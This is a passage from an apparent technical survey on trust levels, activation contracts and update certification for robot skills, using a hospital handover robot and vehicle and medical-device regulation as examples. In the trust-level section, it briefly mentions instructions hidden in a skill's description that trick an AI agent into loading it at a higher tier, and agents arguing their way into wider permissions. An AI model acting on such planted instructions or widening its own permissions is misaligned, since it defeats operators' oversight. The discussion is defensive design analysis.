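One objection to a single trust score is that it hides which evidence is missing. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* converts a score between 0 and 1 into four levels and labels skills that score at least 0.75 "formally verified". Suppose the score were a simple average of four kinds of evidence: formal analysis, origin, community trust and past record. A skill with zero for formal analysis and full marks on the other three would score 0.75 and still get the label.

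Letting the weakest item set the level, as the Xspark survey does, prevents this, but the level alone doesn't show which item was weakest. Two skills may both be at T1, one because it has no reliable fallback and the other because nobody has run it for long enough. The operator has to redesign the first but only needs to test the second. Each record should therefore show the separate grades as well as the level. The level is still useful for automatic rules. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* argues that fixed levels force a clear decision that people can audit and revoke, while a continuous score would let an agent argue its way into gradually wider permissions.

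People may also treat a level earned under specific conditions as if it applied everywhere. "Level 3 for boxes, with gripper A, at two warehouses" easily becomes "a level 3 robot" in a sales brochure. Software can prevent some mistakes by comparing the robot's current configuration and location with the record and returning level 0 if they do not match, but it cannot stop a buyer from misreading the brochure.

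Narrow records also require more supervised trials. Reaching level 3 for all 24 combinations of gripper, camera mount and site mentioned earlier would take 72,000 supervised grasps. An operator can reduce this number by sharing evidence between combinations that behave alike, but has to test that they do. For a rare combination, keeping a person watching may be cheaper than running the trials.

Developers may also try to get a capability promoted instead of improving its behaviour. They could choose easy packages, ask supervisors to step in just before a grasp fails, or keep submitting new versions until one passes. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 bad versions passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

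A reviewer can make this harder by choosing the test packages after the developers have frozen the version, counting interventions, and recording every failed submission. *SoK* warns that a skill's description could contain instructions that trick an AI agent into loading it at a higher tier. *The Agentic Company OS* prevents agents from editing trust levels, which blocks one way to raise them improperly. None of these measures removes the incentive, because developers who know the criteria will tend to improve whatever the criteria measure.

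### Trust in combined skills

Even accurate levels for individual skills do not give the level of a task that combines them. Suppose a robot drives to a shelf, grasps an item and places it in a box, and each skill succeeds 99% of the time. If the failures are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.97

With ten such skills, the figure falls to about 90%.

If each of the three skills still fails on only 1% of tasks when used together, the combination fails on at most 3%, and on fewer if the skills tend to fail on the same tasks. The larger danger is that using the skills together changes their individual success rates.

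For example, engineers may have tested the placing skill only with items in the centre of the gripper. In the full task, one successful grasp in five leaves the item off-centre, and the placing skill succeeds on only 80% of those items. The skill's overall success rate falls to 95.2%, and the rate for the whole task falls to about 93%. The task's failure rate is more than twice that implied by the separate test results, even though each result was correct.

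In *ECM Contracts*, Qin and colleagues point out that a full chain of skills may take too long or repeatedly compete for the same equipment even when every neighbouring pair is compatible. According to the Xspark survey, whole systems can likewise fail because individually sound components rely on incompatible assumptions.

*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at Brown University, develops skills that predict the effects of their actions as they produce them. For instance, a grasping skill could predict that the gripper will hold the item. A planner can use these predictions to combine skills, track progress and replan when something goes wrong. This could catch some failures between skills, but the same model produces both the action and the prediction, so both may be wrong in an unfamiliar situation. The robot also needs to check the result with its sensors.

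The safest approach is to give each combination its own trust level, based on tests of the complete task. Testing every combination is impractical, since 20 skills can form 8,000 sequences of three, so the operator should test the ones the robots use. After an update, *ECM Contracts* requires new validation of every combination that includes a skill whose recovery behaviour has changed. It is sensible to do the same for a retrained skill, even when its description has not changed, because the new version may leave items in the gripper at a different angle.

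## Activation contracts for particular environments

An activation contract states, in a form software can enforce, the conditions under which one version of a capability may control a robot in one kind of environment. Contracts are specific to an environment because a grasping skill that has long worked reliably in a warehouse may still be unsuitable for a hospital ward. The robot checks the conditions before it activates the version and keeps checking them while the version is active. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin et al.) names the idea but does not define it, so this section draws the contract's contents from related designs.

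### What the contract decides

Suppose a hospital robot has a skill for handing objects to people, and a patient asks it for a bottle of water. Several records affect whether the robot may hand over the bottle:

- The interface specification shows whether the parts fit together, for example whether the grasping and handing skills measure positions from the same point.
- The trust level grades the evidence from earlier handovers.
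- The activation contract determines whether this version may run on this robot, in this ward, today.
- The permission check covers a single movement, such as extending the arm towards this patient at this speed.

A version's trust level, its activation contract and the runtime rules can lead to different decisions. A hospital may keep a well-tested version out of the children's ward because nobody has tried it with children, and it may let engineers run an almost untested version in a fenced cell. Even when a version is active, the runtime rules can block a movement because a nurse has stepped in front of the arm. The contract can require a certain trust level, but a high level alone doesn't satisfy it.

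Automated driving has an older equivalent, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions a driving system is designed for, such as dry motorways in daylight. Outside it, the system should stay off, hand control to a driver or bring the car to a safe stop. An operator can narrow the domain without replacing the software, as Waymo did when it restricted freeway driving.

An operational design domain usually describes a whole driving system, while an activation contract applies to one version of one skill. The contract also has to cover more than roads and weather because, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out, general-purpose robots follow open-ended instructions and touch objects whose properties they don't know in advance. A handover skill that is safe with a water bottle may be unsafe with a cup of hot tea in the same room.

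### Designs to build on

The simplest contract would be a single field in a skill's description. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) describes a layer of software between a robot's planner and its motors. Each skill comes in a package with eight fields, one of which states where the skill may run, with values such as "simulation-only", "real-robot-allowed" and "approval-required".

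These values cannot distinguish a fenced cell from a ward, since both contain real robots. The design therefore adds environment profiles. The simulation profile relaxes the force limits and needs no approval. On a real robot, the limits on motion are stricter and a means of rollback is compulsory. In a space shared with people, the robot also has restricted zones and needs approval for some actions. The runtime rules in force depend on three inputs:

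active rules = Π(environment profile, organisation's policy, human authority)

When the planner requests a skill, an admission check can accept the request, reject it, postpone it or refer it to a person. A separate check then applies to the concrete action and can modify it, for example by reducing the speed and force of a grasp near people.

*ECM Contracts* describes the skill itself in much more detail. Qin and colleagues describe each skill along six dimensions, and the examples below come mainly from their grasping skill.

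| Dimension | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Inputs, outputs, units and coordinates | Object position in metres, measured on the robot's map |
| Behaviour | Conditions before, during and after a run | Gripper open and target within 1 metre at the start |
| Resources | Sensors, motors, computing power and exclusive use of parts | Wrist camera, force sensor and 4 GB of graphics memory |
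| Permissions | Physical access, data, networks and record-keeping | May work within 0.5 metres of a person |
| Recovery | Known failures and the response to each | Up to three retries, then a person takes over |
| Version | Version number and dependencies | Arm driver 3.0 or later |

The software compares these descriptions when someone installs, combines or upgrades skills. A fourth check, called runtime admission, runs whenever a program calls a skill and is the only one that uses live conditions. For instance, a navigation skill may require at least 90% confidence in the robot's estimated position. If confidence falls below that, the skill stays installed but the robot is not allowed to use it.

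Runtime admission is necessary because the same command can have different results in different situations. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls this the action-consequence gap. Extending a robot arm by 40 centimetres is harmless in front of an empty chair but dangerous if someone has just sat down in it. An activation contract could use the same headings as the survey's trust levels, such as configuration, task, environment and authority.

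*DynaHarness* (2026), a system that coordinates robot skills, adds time limits and refusals. Its execution contract applies to each command rather than to a whole environment. Each command has a maximum number of steps and a lease, permission that expires after a set time. The system refuses a command and records why if it cannot work out the command's physical details or confirm its preconditions. In one simulated task, it refused to push a plate to the front of a stove, then picked the plate up and placed it there instead. The Shanghai monograph also includes skill contracts in its account of robot software.

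### A contract for handing objects to people

The example contract below combines these parts for version 3.2 of a handing skill. Its numbers are invented, and its trust levels come from the earlier example ladder. In the fenced test cell, the robot hands objects to a stand fitted with a force sensor.

| Term | Fenced test cell | Shared ward |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Hardware revision B, grasping skill 1.x, calibration less than 30 days old | The same, plus person tracker 5.1 |
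| Evidence | Trust level 2 | Trust level 3, with trials in similar wards |
| Place | Map position inside the cell, gate switch closed | Map position inside ward 4 or 5 |
| People | Nobody inside, confirmed by an engineer | One person within reach, who has asked for the object |
| Objects | Test weights up to 2 kg | Listed items up to 0.5 kg, none hot or sharp |
| Hand speed | Up to 1 metre per second | Up to 0.25 metres per second |
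| Contact force | Up to 60 newtons | Up to 15 newtons |
| Approval | Engineer, for each session | Nurse in charge, for each shift |
| Monitoring | Gate switch and force sensor | Force sensor and person tracker, at least 10 readings a second |
| Fallback | Stop and hold the object | Stop, keep a light grip and call a nurse |
| Expiry | 90 days, or any change in configuration | 30 days, or any change in configuration |

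Each term needs a source that software can read, so "the patient is calm" can be a term only if a nurse enters it. Readings also need a maximum age, here 0.2 seconds for the force sensor and person tracker. In that time, the hand can move 5 centimetres at ward speed and a visitor walking at 1.5 metres per second can cover 30, so the two could be 35 centimetres closer than the latest reading shows. The robot therefore has to start slowing down well before anyone is within reach.

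The skill may run at full test speed in the empty cell because the gate is closed, the map position matches the cell, and an engineer has started a session. If someone opens the gate, the arm stops rather than continuing under the gentler ward terms, because the cell isn't a listed ward and still contains test weights too heavy for ward use.

In the ward, a nurse has approved handovers for the shift and a patient asks for water. All the contract's conditions are met, so the arm moves forward slowly. Then a visitor leans over the bed, which puts two people within reach. The robot pauses with the bottle in its hand and continues when the visitor steps back. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* has a similar example, in which a robot pauses while someone is close and waits for clearance to resume.

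The visitor interrupts one handover, but the version remains active. The contract's terms on configuration, evidence and place should determine whether the version is active, while its terms on people and live readings should determine whether a handover may start or continue. Otherwise, the robot might switch versions every time a visitor walked past.

The failed sensor is the hardest case. Suppose the force sensor stops working just as the patient takes hold of the bottle. The contract's conditions no longer hold, but if the robot froze, the patient would be pulling against a locked hand, and if it let go immediately, the bottle might fall. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that stopping can be dangerous when a robot is carrying a load or touching someone. The fallback has to work without the failed sensor, so the robot stops moving forward but keeps a grip light enough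 for the patient to pull the bottle free. Engineers would have to test that grip beforehand with every listed object.

A sensor can also freeze and keep sending its last value, so every reading looks recent. A half-kilogram bottle weighs about 5 newtons, so lifting it should change the force reading. If the reading doesn't change, the software should treat the force as unknown and have the robot put the bottle down before it approaches anyone.

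### An upgrade with the same inputs

The grasping skill that picks up the bottle may also change. Suppose it receives the upgrade described in *ECM Contracts*. Version 2.0 takes the same inputs as version 1.0 but needs a graphics processor to run a learned model that plans the grasp. It retries in a new pose instead of squeezing harder. It also outputs a confidence level, which other programs may or may not use.

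Comparing the inputs would reveal no problem. But the contract above specifies grasping skill 1.x, so it would stop the new version from supporting handovers. That gives engineers a reason to examine the changes for each environment.

In the ward, the new grasping skill could slow the person tracker if both use the same graphics processor. Suppose the tracker normally produces 12 readings a second, but only six while the skill is running. The ward's contract requires 10, so the robot isn't allowed to hand anything over. The test cell's contract doesn't require a person tracker, so the upgrade can go ahead there.

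The new retry behaviour also has different effects in the two places. Trying another pose may be gentler on the bottle than squeezing harder, but the arm needs more room. It sweeps through empty space in the cell, but beside a bed it might hit a drip stand or a visitor's arm. The hospital could allow only one retry in the ward, and only above the robot's own tray.

The compatibility classes in *ECM Contracts* would require new validation for both changes. An activation contract also specifies where the new version may run in the meantime. The engineers could approve version 2.0 for the cell and keep version 1.0 in the wards until they have fixed the tracker and tested the retries.

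### What the experiments support

No published experiment has tested a complete activation contract of this kind on a fleet, so the evidence concerns its parts. The checks in *ECM Contracts* predicted 31% of the documented bugs in one collection and 62% in another, and they did much better on some of the six dimensions than on others. Some bugs count under more than one dimension, so the totals for each dimension overlap.

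| Dimension | Bugs predicted, ROS 1 collection | Bugs predicted, ROS 2 collection |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 6 of 18 | 5 of 7 |
| Signature | 4 of 14 | 0 of 5 |
| Resources | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| Behaviour | 0 of 8 | 3 of 6 |
| Recovery | 0 | 0 of 2 |
| Permissions | No documented bugs | No documented bugs |

The two resource bugs are the clearest success, because the existing methods found neither. In one, two programs sent commands to the same wheels. Qin and colleagues reproduced this with a small simulated robot, which moved forward between 37 and 77 centimetres in four seconds when one program controlled it, but no more than 8 centimetres when both did. The three behaviour bugs add little evidence of success, since ROS 2 already detects the same mismatches in its message settings.

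The group knew about the bugs when it reconstructed the skills' descriptions, so it could have written the answers into the descriptions. To check this, an automated agent with no information about the bugs rebuilt the relevant fields from public files. It confirmed all 20 of the remaining successful predictions, but it also found errors, and correcting them lowered the ROS 2 result from 71% to 62%. The check makes the surviving predictions more believable, but the samples are small, and the 95% confidence intervals start at 18% for the first collection and 39% for the second.

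The main difficulty with the ward contract is that its permission and recovery dimensions still lack evidence from real bugs. These dimensions determine how close the arm may come to a patient and what it does when a sensor fails. Qin and colleagues justify both by citing access-control methods and safety standards.

The checks also assume that developers describe their skills truthfully. If a developer declares that the handing skill stays half a metre from the patient's face, but it sometimes comes within 20 centimetres, comparing descriptions won't reveal the error, so the operator also needs measurements from trials.

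In experiment E5 of *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin and colleagues ran their upgrade pipeline under three deployment profiles: one for simulation, a strict one for real robots and one for spaces shared with people. All the runs used simulated robots.

| Profile | Faulty versions stopped | Reported "FAR" | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 100% | 54.4% | 77.3% |
| Strict | 100% | 58.9% | 75.7% |
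| Shared with people | 100% | 64.4% | 75.4% |

As in the screening experiment, "FAR" doesn't fit the paper's definition and appears to mean the share of good versions rejected. If E5 used the same 18 good versions as the screening experiment, with five seeds, there were 90 decisions about good versions. Rejecting 49, 53 and 58 of them gives exactly the three reported percentages, which supports this reading. None of those percentages corresponds to a whole number of the 120 decisions about faulty versions.

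On this reading, moving from the simulation profile to the shared one blocked nine more good versions but no more faulty ones, because the pipeline had already stopped all the faulty ones. E5 therefore shows that the profiles can make admission stricter, but not that the extra strictness prevents harm. The results are also averages over many versions, so they don't show whether any particular version passed in simulation and failed near people for a good reason.

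In 1,000 randomised simulated trials, the system in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions and detected 61.3% of the violations that arose during execution. The detection rate mostly reflects the sensitivity that Qin and colleagues set for the detectors in advance. They used settings of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, each for a quarter of the trials, which gives an average of 0.60. A hospital would have to measure how often its own person tracker misses a visitor.

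*DynaHarness* succeeded from 75.2% of 800 new starting positions in simulation, compared with 17.5% for the learned controller alone. This is weak evidence for its contract, because most of the advantage depends on seven of its hand-written skills for contact with objects. When the researchers removed those skills, success fell from 74.0% to 16.6%. The tests on a real robot had only ten trials per task.

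### When the robot mistakes its surroundings

A contract protects people only if the robot correctly identifies its environment. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* proves that every request must pass both the admission check and the check on the action before it reaches the motors, provided no route bypasses them. But both checks depend on the environment profile, so if a robot in a ward has the test-cell profile, its requests can go through both checks and still be judged by the wrong rules. Experiment E5 could not reveal this problem because the experimenters assigned the profile.

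Even a rare recognition error can be dangerous. Suppose the hospital robot identifies rooms with a camera, and its software always recognises the test cell but mistakes a ward for the cell in 1% of ward checks. If the robot makes 100 of every 10,000 checks in the cell and the other 9,900 in wards, it will report "cell" correctly 100 times and wrongly 99 times. Almost half of its "cell" results are therefore wrong, and each wrong result could let the arm move near patients at four times the ward speed.

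#### Information from outside the robot

The contract above requires a closed gate switch, a matching map position and an engineer's confirmation, and doesn't rely on the camera to identify the cell. If the map wrongly places a robot from the ward in the cell once in 1,000 checks, and its errors are independent of the camera's, requiring both the camera and the map to indicate the cell would reduce the 99 false results to about 0.1.

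The errors may not be independent. Suppose the hospital turns the old test cell into a waiting room but leaves the fence in place and forgets to update the map. The camera and the map will both be wrong for as long as the room is in use. A gate switch helps because it measures something else, but only if it is still connected and nobody has taped it down.

Outside information can also be out of date. A list of rooms occupied at eight in the morning is weak evidence of which rooms are occupied at noon. Each item should carry the time it was observed and a maximum age, after which the robot treats it as unknown. The hospital also has to decide what happens when the network fails, since every robot that depends on the list will lose it at the same time.

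#### Location limits

A location limit is easier to check than a description of a scene. If staff have marked wards 4 and 5 on the robot's map, the robot can check its position against the map instead of classifying the room from how it looks. Location limits work best where the surroundings are stable and the robot can measure its position reliably.

But conditions at a location can change. Ward 4 may have a wet floor, and a normally empty corridor may fill with people during a fire alarm. For a self-driving car, a familiar road may be flooded. The contract should therefore limit where the skill may run and use other terms to cover the conditions that change there.

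#### Treating "unknown" as "no"

A contract can use three values for each condition: true, false and unknown. The safest simple rule is:

may run = yes only if every condition is true

The answer is "no" if any condition is false or unknown. The system in *DynaHarness* similarly refuses a command when it cannot confirm the command's preconditions.

This rule can make a skill unavailable even when every condition is true. If a contract has ten independent conditions and the robot can establish each of them 99.5% of the time, it can establish all ten only 0.995^10, or about 95%, of the time. The skill will then be unavailable for more than an hour a day. Staff who are tired of waiting may ask for looser limits or find ways around the checks. It is better to keep the list short and repair the sensors that cause most of the refusals.

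The rule also cannot correct a confident mistake. In the camera example, all 99 false results are "cell", not "unknown", so they would satisfy that condition. A confidence threshold may change some of these to "unknown", but a learned classifier can give a wrong result with high confidence in a room unlike those in its training data.

#### Making mistakes less harmful

The hospital can make the ward terms the default wherever handovers are allowed and use the faster test terms only with proof that the robot is in the locked cell. Mistaking the cell for a ward then only slows testing. Mistaking a ward for the cell would still be dangerous, so the proof should come from equipment such as the gate switch rather than from the camera alone. The hospital could also use robots in the wards whose hardware cannot exceed the ward's speed limit. A recognition error could not make these robots exceed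 the limit, but engineers would need a different robot for high-speed tests.

Engineers should also test recognition separately from the handing skill and count the two kinds of mistake separately. By the rule of three, they would need about 30,000 independent ward checks without a false "cell" result to support an error rate below one in 10,000. Thousands of images from the same bed would not count as independent checks.

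A shadow run suits this test well because the robot can guess which room it is in without changing the room. Engineers can compare each guess with a verified record of the robot's location. They can collect this evidence during normal work, before a "cell" result affects the arm's speed.

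## Whether approval survives an update

A certifier who approves a robot tests it with the software it has at the time. Suppose a certifier approves a warehouse arm in March with version 1 of its grasping skill, and the maker then releases a retrained version every week. By the end of the year, the arm has had about 40 new versions that the certifier has not tested.

There are three main ways to deal with this:

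- The certifier approves every version. The approval then always matches the software, but if testing takes three weeks, each weekly version is out of date before it passes. Urgent repairs have to wait as well.
- The certifier approves the maker's process for testing and releasing versions. New versions can go out without delay, but a good process can still let a bad version through.
- The certifier approves a range of changes in advance, such as new weights but not a new gripper. This is only as good as the limits on what a new version may do.

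### One identity for many versions

*ICAN-Deploy*, from May 2026, takes advance approval unusually far. Qin and colleagues start from the fact that cloud software identifies a running system by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Each new version changes the hash, so if a robot's certificate refers to the hash, every update breaks the link between the robot and its certificate. The safest response is then to certify the robot again for each trial.

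Their solution is to leave version numbers out of the fingerprint:

identity hash = SHA-256(behaviour prompt ‖ environment rules ‖ runtime rules ‖ capability names ‖ operator's profile ‖ runtime version)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. The capability names are a sorted list such as "grasp, place". Each skill's version is in a separate table that the hash doesn't cover, and a second table holds the version on trial. The paper follows one update of the grasping skill from version 1.0.0 to 1.1.0. The last column below shows what happens in a comparison variant whose hash includes the version numbers.

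| Step | Active version | Version on trial | Start of identity hash | Hash in the comparison variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.0.0 | None | 1a4bcc4f | First |
| Validation and shadow run | 1.0.0 | None | 1a4bcc4f | First |
| Trial begins | 1.0.0 | 1.1.0 | 1a4bcc4f | Second |
| Measurements pass | 1.0.0 | 1.1.0 | 1a4bcc4f | Second |
| Promotion | 1.1.0 | None | 1a4bcc4f | Third |

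Qin and colleagues ran 100 updates on a simulated arm, and the hash was the same at all 400 recorded steps. In another 100 updates with the comparison variant, every update produced three different hashes.

They also made the program that collects the measurements crash during 50 trials, and the software withdrew the new version each time. When they removed the code that handles such crashes, the new version stayed active after all 50 trials ended. The result is useful whatever goes into the hash, because without that code an operator could believe a robot had returned to its old version when it hadn't.

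The trials provide very little evidence about grasping. Each lasted 30 seconds and included five grasp commands. Even if all five grasps had succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. An operator can set a longer trial, but one of the paper's software tests confirms that a version that receives no work during its trial is promoted rather than withdrawn. For a robot near people, withdrawing it by default would be safer.

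### What an unchanged hash can support

*ICAN-Deploy* claims in its abstract that a system certified once can "ship arbitrary capability evolution under that same certification", as long as only the versions of existing skills change. The experiment does not support a claim this broad.

A hash depends only on the data that go into it, so if the version numbers are left out, changing them can't change the hash. Besides the 100 updates, Qin and colleagues checked this property with a proof, an automated search of every state the update process can reach, and a program that scans the code for forbidden changes. They concede that "three independent corroborations of a tautology are still a tautology", but reply that the property isn't empty because the comparison variant loses it. That is fair, but the variant's result also follows from the definition. The checks do show that the program has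 no bug that changes a protected field.

They also concede that a constant identity does not mean constant behaviour. A later version of a grasping capability could use much more torque, a change they call "invisible to identity yet real to physics". The picking model that started dropping glossy mailers would keep its hash too. If the certifier tested version 1.0.0, an unchanged hash does not show that the results apply to version 1.1.0.

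The hash does cover the environment rules and runtime rules, so if it hasn't changed, the robot still has the rules it was certified with. A certifier could approve the limits instead of the skill, by testing that the arm can't exceed a certain force or speed whatever the grasping model outputs. That approval could reasonably remain valid after the model is retrained. It would cover harm that the limits prevent, such as crushing a hand, but not harm that can happen within them, such as dropping a heavy carton on someone's foot.

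The choice of fields has odd effects. Adding a harmless skill for waving at visitors changes the robot's identity, but replacing every weight in the grasping model does not. The rules would also make a quick safety restriction harder to introduce than a retrained model. If the operator responds to an accident by tightening the force limit, the identity changes and the robot may need a new certificate, whereas if the maker sends out a new model, the old certificate still appears to apply.

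The formula omits hardware, so an arm could get a different gripper or camera mount and keep its hash, unless someone has written those parts into the rule files. Under the same formula, a new version of the runtime software or a new behaviour prompt would change the identity, although Qin and colleagues write that it changes only when the skill names, the operator's profile or the rules change. A security patch to the runtime could therefore give every robot in the fleet a new identity on the same day.

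The argument for accepting these drawbacks is cost. With a million robots and one update a week, Qin and colleagues count about a million identity changes a week, each of which has to reach the operator's certification records, the insurer and the regulator. But if all the robots receive the same version, that version needs only one assessment, and software can update the records afterward. The main expense is testing each version, which is just as necessary when the hash is unchanged.

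A simpler way to keep a stable identity is to give each robot a permanent identifier for its ownership, permissions and history, and a separate fingerprint of its exact configuration. The certificate can then list the configurations it covers. After an accident, investigators would need the fingerprint anyway to find out which version was moving the arm. They could work this out from the log that *ICAN-Deploy* keeps, but not from its identity hash alone.

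### The comparison with Uptane

In *ICAN-Deploy*, Qin and colleagues name Uptane, a security framework for updating car software, as the closest existing design. They write that identity changes with every Uptane update because the maker signs new metadata each time. They think this is acceptable for cars, which they expect to be updated about monthly, but too burdensome for robots whose makers retrain models every day.

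The Uptane standard confirms part of this description, since a maker does sign new metadata for each update. Two repositories split the signing. One signs metadata for every file the maker has released, and the other signs the selection of files that a particular car should install. An attacker who controls only the second repository can't make a car accept a file that the first has never signed.

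But the new signatures identify files, not the car. The car keeps its identification number, its computers keep their serial numbers and keys, and the maker can sign the next update with the same keys as the last one. The comparison table in *ICAN-Deploy* also lists key rotation as Uptane's rollback method. In the Uptane standard, makers replace keys that have expired or may have been stolen, and doing so doesn't restore earlier software.

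Uptane verifies that an update is genuine and intended for the car receiving it. It does not check whether the car is still approved to drive with that update, so signing new metadata does not affect that approval. Uptane's second repository selects files for each car, so a maker can also use it for a staged rollout.

### Road vehicles

Car makers already work under rules for this problem. In most countries that follow UN vehicle regulations, an authority approves a type of vehicle, and the maker may then sell all vehicles of that type. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, adds rules for software updates to cars, goods vehicles, trailers and some agricultural machines. It does not cover warehouse arms, but its design is useful for robots because it combines approval of a process with a check on each update.

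UN Regulation No. 156, in Glama's copy of the original English text, requires the maker to first obtain a certificate for its software update management system, meaning its procedures for preparing, checking and delivering updates. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can inspect the system at any time and withdraw the certificate. If the certificate expires rather than being withdrawn, vehicle types that are already approved keep their approval. According to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, assessors examine the maker's documents, interview the people involved, and test a sample vehicle to see whether the maker has done what the documents describe.

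For each update, the maker then has to:

- identify the target vehicles and check the update against their last known hardware and software
- assess whether the update affects any approved system, or adds or changes a function
- consider whether the earlier test results still cover the vehicle
- record the purpose of the update, its effects, and whether the maker asked for a new approval
- confirm that the update has passed verification and validation.

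If a change affects the vehicle's technical performance or the documents the regulation requires, the maker notifies the authority. The authority can decide that the existing approval still holds or ask for another test report. An update that needs a skilled task, such as recalibrating a sensor, may proceed only when a qualified person is present or in control of the process. Robot makers could easily adopt this last rule, since a new vision model may also need recalibration.

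If an update to a car's steering software only corrects the wording of a warning message, the steering approval is probably unaffected. If the update changes how strongly the motor turns the wheels, the results of the approval tests may no longer apply to the car, and the maker may need to have the approval extended.

#### An identifier that changes when the approval does

Regulation 156 addresses the identity problem with the RXSWIN, a software identification number tied to one set of approved characteristics, such as steering. The maker must change the number when an update leads to an extended or new approval, but can keep it for other updates.

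The RXSWIN, like the hash in *ICAN-Deploy*, can stay the same through many software versions. A change to the RXSWIN depends on an assessment of what the update does, while a change to the hash depends on which data field the update touches. The car maker must also keep a register, open to auditors, that lists the exact software versions and their fingerprints under each RXSWIN before and after every update. This system undermines the claim in *ICAN-Deploy* that vehicle certification is built around a new identity for each update.

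The weak point is the maker's assessment of whether an update affects approved performance. An engineer can usually tell whether a new warning message affects the steering, but the maker would have to repeat the tests to know whether the old results still hold for a retrained braking model. If ten updates a year affected approved performance and the maker missed one in ten, about one update a year would reach the road without the approval it needed.

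#### Dates and unsettled questions

In the EU, the rules have applied since July 2022 to new vehicle types whose makers issue updates that affect approved characteristics, and since July 2024 to all new types. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, they have also applied since 7 July 2026 to new complete vehicles that receive such updates, and will apply from July 2029 to vehicles that a second manufacturer finishes.

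In November 2025, the UN forum that writes the regulation adopted a revision to its rules on software identification numbers. The vote was 42 to none, according to *UN R156* on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. Under the interpretation in a later document on the site, the rules require a number for every approval that the maker assesses during an update, unless the maker plans no updates for that system. Such revisions take effect unless enough countries object within six months (European Commission, 2025). An amendment to another regulation from the same meeting took effect on 4 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so this one probably took effect around then.

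Officials are still working out how updates fit with existing approvals. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a November 2025 action plan, vehicles now have to comply at several points in their lives, not only when they go on sale. The plan proposes a numbering system for approvals that makers extend because of updates. A May 2026 proposal would let a maker apply for separate software approvals for new cars and for cars already registered. This would help when the two groups run different versions, which is normal during a staged rollout.

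Another dispute is whether the same authority should certify the update process and approve the vehicle. Germany proposed this, reporting a case in which two different authorities had done so, which made assessment and enforcement difficult. The UK replied that the proposal would have large consequences for makers that deal with several authorities. The same problem could arise with robots if the body that tested the robot had to rely on another body's audit of the maker's process.

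ISO 24089, published in 2023, is the closest technical standard, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency. The UN guidance on interpreting Regulation 156 refers to it, but that guidance isn't mandatory.

### Medical devices

US law offers the clearest example of advance approval. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. If a later change stays within the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need to file another submission for it.

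In its final guidance on AI-enabled devices, issued in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan describe the intended changes and the methods for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that looks for strokes on brain scans could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would state which test images the maker will use and how many strokes the new version must find, and a version that found fewer would be outside the plan.

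This is much narrower than a promise that the software's name won't change, because the plan limits both the kind of change and the results. A comparable plan for the warehouse arm might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Part of the plan | Terms for the grasping skill |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | New weights trained on additional picks |
| Excluded changes | New gripper, higher force limit, new kind of task |
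| Test | At least 1,000 picks of each package type, with both versions tried on comparable packages |
| Required result | No package type more than three percentage points below the version that the certifier tested |
| Release | Staged rollout, with a gate for each gripper revision |
| If a version fails | It stays off until the certifier has reviewed it |

The required result for each version is relative to the version the certifier tested, not last week's. If each version only had to stay within three percentage points of its predecessor, ten updates could lower the success rate on mailers from 95% to 65% without breaking the rule. Similarly, under US law, a maker that seeks clearance for a new device by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the version the FDA originally authorised, not one since changed under a plan.

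Even a careful plan can miss a fault caused by retraining, because the certifier has to decide in advance which package types to test, and the fault may appear only with a type nobody listed. Good results in a staged rollout can reduce this risk, which is a reason to include the rollout in the plan.

### Machinery and AI in the European Union

Two EU laws use the term "substantial modification" but define it differently. Under the Machinery Regulation of 2023, whose main rules are due to apply from 20 January 2027, the term covers physical and digital changes to a machine already on the market or in use. To qualify, a change must be one the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and it must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also make certain further protection necessary, such as new guards that require changes to the safety control system. Whoever makes such a change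 takes on the manufacturer's duties, including assessing the machine again.

Suppose a warehouse installs another company's grasping model, which moves the arm so fast that the existing fence no longer protects people. If the warehouse then has to add a light barrier and connect it to the safety controls, it has probably made a substantial modification. A weekly model update that the original maker had planned would usually not count as one, but the maker still has to meet the regulation's safety requirements.

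Under the AI Act of 2024, a change to an AI system is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. A change to the system's intended purpose can also count. A substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new assessment, but these high-risk rules don't apply yet.

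The Act allows advance approval of changes to systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them beforehand and described them in the technical documents. A plan like the one for the warehouse arm comes close to meeting this provision. An unchanged list of skill names would be a poor substitute, because it doesn't limit how well or badly the skills perform.

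### Whether the law requires staged rollout

None of these rules makes staged rollout a general requirement. Under Regulation 156, a maker that has assessed an update, checked its compatibility and kept the right records could send it to every compatible car on the same night. The regulation does require that a car can restore its earlier software or enter a safe state if an update fails or stops halfway, but this doesn't cover an update that installs correctly and then makes the car steer badly.

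The records the regulation requires would still make a staged rollout easier, because a maker that can identify the target vehicles and their configurations can also divide them into cohorts. Sanghi argues that a staged rollout can in turn help a maker satisfy an auditor. The maker would assess the update's impact before release, record the decision and supporting measurements for each cohort, and publish a report afterward. This is an engineer's advice, not a legal interpretation, but an auditor would learn more from such records than from a description of the process alone, because they show what the maker did when the results were bad.

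A regulator could also stage its approval, much as a trust level rises with evidence. It could approve a version for 50 robots first and extend the approval when the results from those robots meet agreed limits.

### How Waymo approves a release

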